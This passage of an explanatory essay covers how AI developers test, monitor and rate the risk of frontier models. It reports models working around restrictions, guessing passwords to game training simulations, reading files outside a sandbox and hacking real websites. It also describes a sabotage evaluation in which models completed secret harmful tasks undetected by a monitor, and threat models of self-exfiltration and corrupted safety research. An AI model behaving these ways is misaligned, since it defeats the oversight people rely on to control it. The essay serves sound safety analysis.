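Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. When Anthropic monitored its employees' use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model worked around restrictions to complete the user's task in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. If a behaviour appeared at random in 1 of every 10,000 test sessions, a test with 4,100 sessions would have a 66% chance of missing it. Testers can improve their chances by writing scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour, but only if they have thought of it. Anthropic regards the difficulty of studying very rare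 behaviour as an inherent limit of such tests.

A test can also become outdated as models improve. Anthropic trains its models partly on simulated computers, where they practise everyday tasks. It had checked these simulations for loopholes using older models, which weren't capable enough to find some of the loopholes that Mythos 5.1 found. Some simulations showed a login screen without supplying a password, and so rewarded guessing. In a later test of this situation, every Claude model Anthropic had released tried to guess or otherwise find a password in every trial.

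The company then inspected all of these simulations, found that around half rewarded cheating or left room for it, and temporarily removed those from future training. An engineer's rock sample stays useful as long as the ground doesn't change, but a check on a simulated computer can become unreliable even if nobody alters the simulation, because a more capable model can do things in it that its predecessor couldn't.

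### Limited use before wider release

After the incidents, OpenAI paused access to its long-running model. It built new tests from what had gone wrong, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can stop the work and alert the user. It then restored limited access. Planners recommend this kind of staged plan under deep uncertainty.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. By July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

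This is encouraging, but the tests came from failures that OpenAI had already noticed. They show that the company can now catch similar behaviour, but provide little evidence about kinds of failure that have not yet occurred. OpenAI itself says that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do.

Limited use by employees reduces the uncertainty that comes from artificial tests. Employees bring real tasks, which may last for days, and the model has no staged scenario to recognise. But employees are not typical of the people who will eventually use the model, since few are trying to commit fraud, for example. A model might also behave differently when it has access to a bank or a power station instead of a programmer's files.

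Stopping doesn't undo what has already happened. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had submitted to the public website, but several competitors in the contest had already used the method in their own entries, and a series of later record-breaking entries cited it. The leak did little harm because the method was for training a small language model in fewer steps. Publishing instructions for a weapon would have been much more serious.

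Someone also has to notice the problem. Mowshowitz points out that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. In three cases, a model had hacked into a real website.

The fewer incidents a monitor catches, the less a lack of detected incidents shows about the true rate. If employees use a model a million times and a perfect monitor finds no serious incidents, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million. If the monitor catches only one in ten serious incidents, the same result rules out only rates above about 30 in a million. Developers can't make this correction for types of incident they don't know their monitor is missing.

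A short period of use also provides less evidence. Anthropic says its evidence about Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than its evidence about Mythos 5, because employees had used the newer model less. It didn't think the difference was large enough to change its conclusion.

### A risk rating that rose because of doubt

Anthropic publishes a rating, in words, of the risk that its models will act against people's intentions in a way that contributes to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated it "very low" again in February 2026, and again on 24 July in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

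Three weeks later, Anthropic changed the rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company published the new assessment on 14 August, in a report covering the period up to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

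Anthropic explained the decision more fully in the September card for Fable 5.1. It had raised the rating to reflect "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, but it still believed its arguments probably supported a lower rating. So Anthropic had become less sure of its reasoning without finding a specific error in it.

It can make sense to raise a risk estimate when an unexpected incident reduces confidence in the argument behind it, as the formula from Ord and colleagues shows. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if an argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not. Someone who is 99.9% sure of the argument should put the total at about 1 in 50,000. If an incident reduces their confidence to 99%, the total rises to about 1 in 9,000, although the estimate from the argument is still 1 in 100,000.

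Doubt about an estimate doesn't always raise it, but it usually does when the estimate is very small. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 can be too high by at most 1 in 100,000, but it could be too low by a thousand times that amount.

The incidents were also evidence about the world. If a company's models can reach the internet more than 140,000 times without anyone noticing, there is reason to doubt other claims that depend on the company noticing things. This correction doesn't require a special theory of self-generated uncertainty. A seismologist would make the same sort of correction after discovering that an instrument had been faulty for months.

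Because the ratings are words, a reader can't tell how large the correction was. "Low" could mean twice as much risk as "very low" or a hundred times as much. The "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack in 1951 was similarly vague. The practical consequences of the correction are also unclear. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger internal model, known as Model 2, but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the rating still at "low".

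### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI introduced safety cases for its models in 2026, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic's risk reports serve a similar purpose for all of its models together. The February 2026 *Risk Report* already divided its argument about sabotage into numbered claims, and the August report went further.

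Mowshowitz goes through the eight claims in the August report. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. The report also claims that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little catastrophic harm, and that a severe hidden problem affecting a model's behaviour in most situations is very unlikely. Anthropic is less confident about a hidden problem that appears only in certain conditions, but still expects the harm from it to be low.

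Models' ability to recognize tests matters most for that last claim. Mowshowitz observes that the condition could be the model's confidence that it isn't in a test. No number of ordinary tests would find such a problem. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true of current models but considers the arguments for it weak, since they mostly just appeal to experience.

The first claim is easier to test. Anthropic gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one on a real computer system, and tells it to complete both without making a monitor suspicious. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Under similar conditions, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded in 15% of attempts in both settings, against the weaker monitor Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 wasn't significantly better at undermining the company's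 current oversight, partly because the oversight had also improved.

If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, a plan that needed five such successes in a row would work about once in 1,900 tries. So a model with this ability would probably fail at a long campaign of sabotage. But one success might be enough if it disabled the monitoring. The result supports Anthropic's claim only for harms that require a model to avoid suspicion many times.

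Many of the other claims depend on this one. According to Mowshowitz, the August report accepts that they would fail if models were good at concealment. Eight claims that share an assumption provide less protection than independent claims, such as the arguments about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider.

Anthropic also claims to have considered enough ways things could go wrong. It lists eight, including a model secretly corrupting safety research, copying itself out of the company's control and undermining decisions in government. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out these eight is good evidence about unlisted dangers only if the company didn't prepare for the eight in particular. If it did, it could rule them out without having dealt with the others.

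A safety case reduces the uncertainty that comes from unclear reasoning. The company has to write down its assumptions, and critics can then say which step they reject. A safety case can also set out what would happen if people or rival companies reacted in different ways. But it can't make a model less opaque, and it may create false confidence if readers assume that a long, careful document covers everything.

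### Outside assessors

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in the result and may miss its own mistakes. Anthropic used Mythos 5, which had also been used as examiner and judge, to review its assessment of Mythos 5.1. The review described the assessment as accurate but listed some missing concerns, including an internally identified gap in the tests' coverage of rare, serious behaviour. This review was useful, but it is a weak substitute for one from outside the company.

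METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's argument from February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR had access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. This doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high.

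Outside testers may also see things the company can't. In one of thousands of trials run by one of Anthropic's partners, Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, which nobody had reported at the time. Anthropic rated the incident as minor because the model didn't try to hide what it had done and changed nothing outside the test.

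Access limits how much outside testers can learn. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten working days to run a small number of tests of the model's ability to do AI research. Much of its other evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It stressed that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds.

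Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access later in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company on agreed topics. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

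Assessors with this kind of access can reduce the uncertainty that comes from secrecy. They can look at failed tests that a company left out of its report and ask the employees who ran them what happened. They may also reduce the risk of shared mistakes if they design some of their own tests instead of checking the company's. A model that has learned to recognise its developer's usual test scenarios might be less able to recognise another organisation's.

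Even with staff access, the model itself remains opaque, because the staff can't explain it either. An assessor inside one company also can't foresee how attackers will adapt or what rival companies will do after a release. If assessors rely on the same AI models as the company to run tests and judge answers, they may miss the same things.
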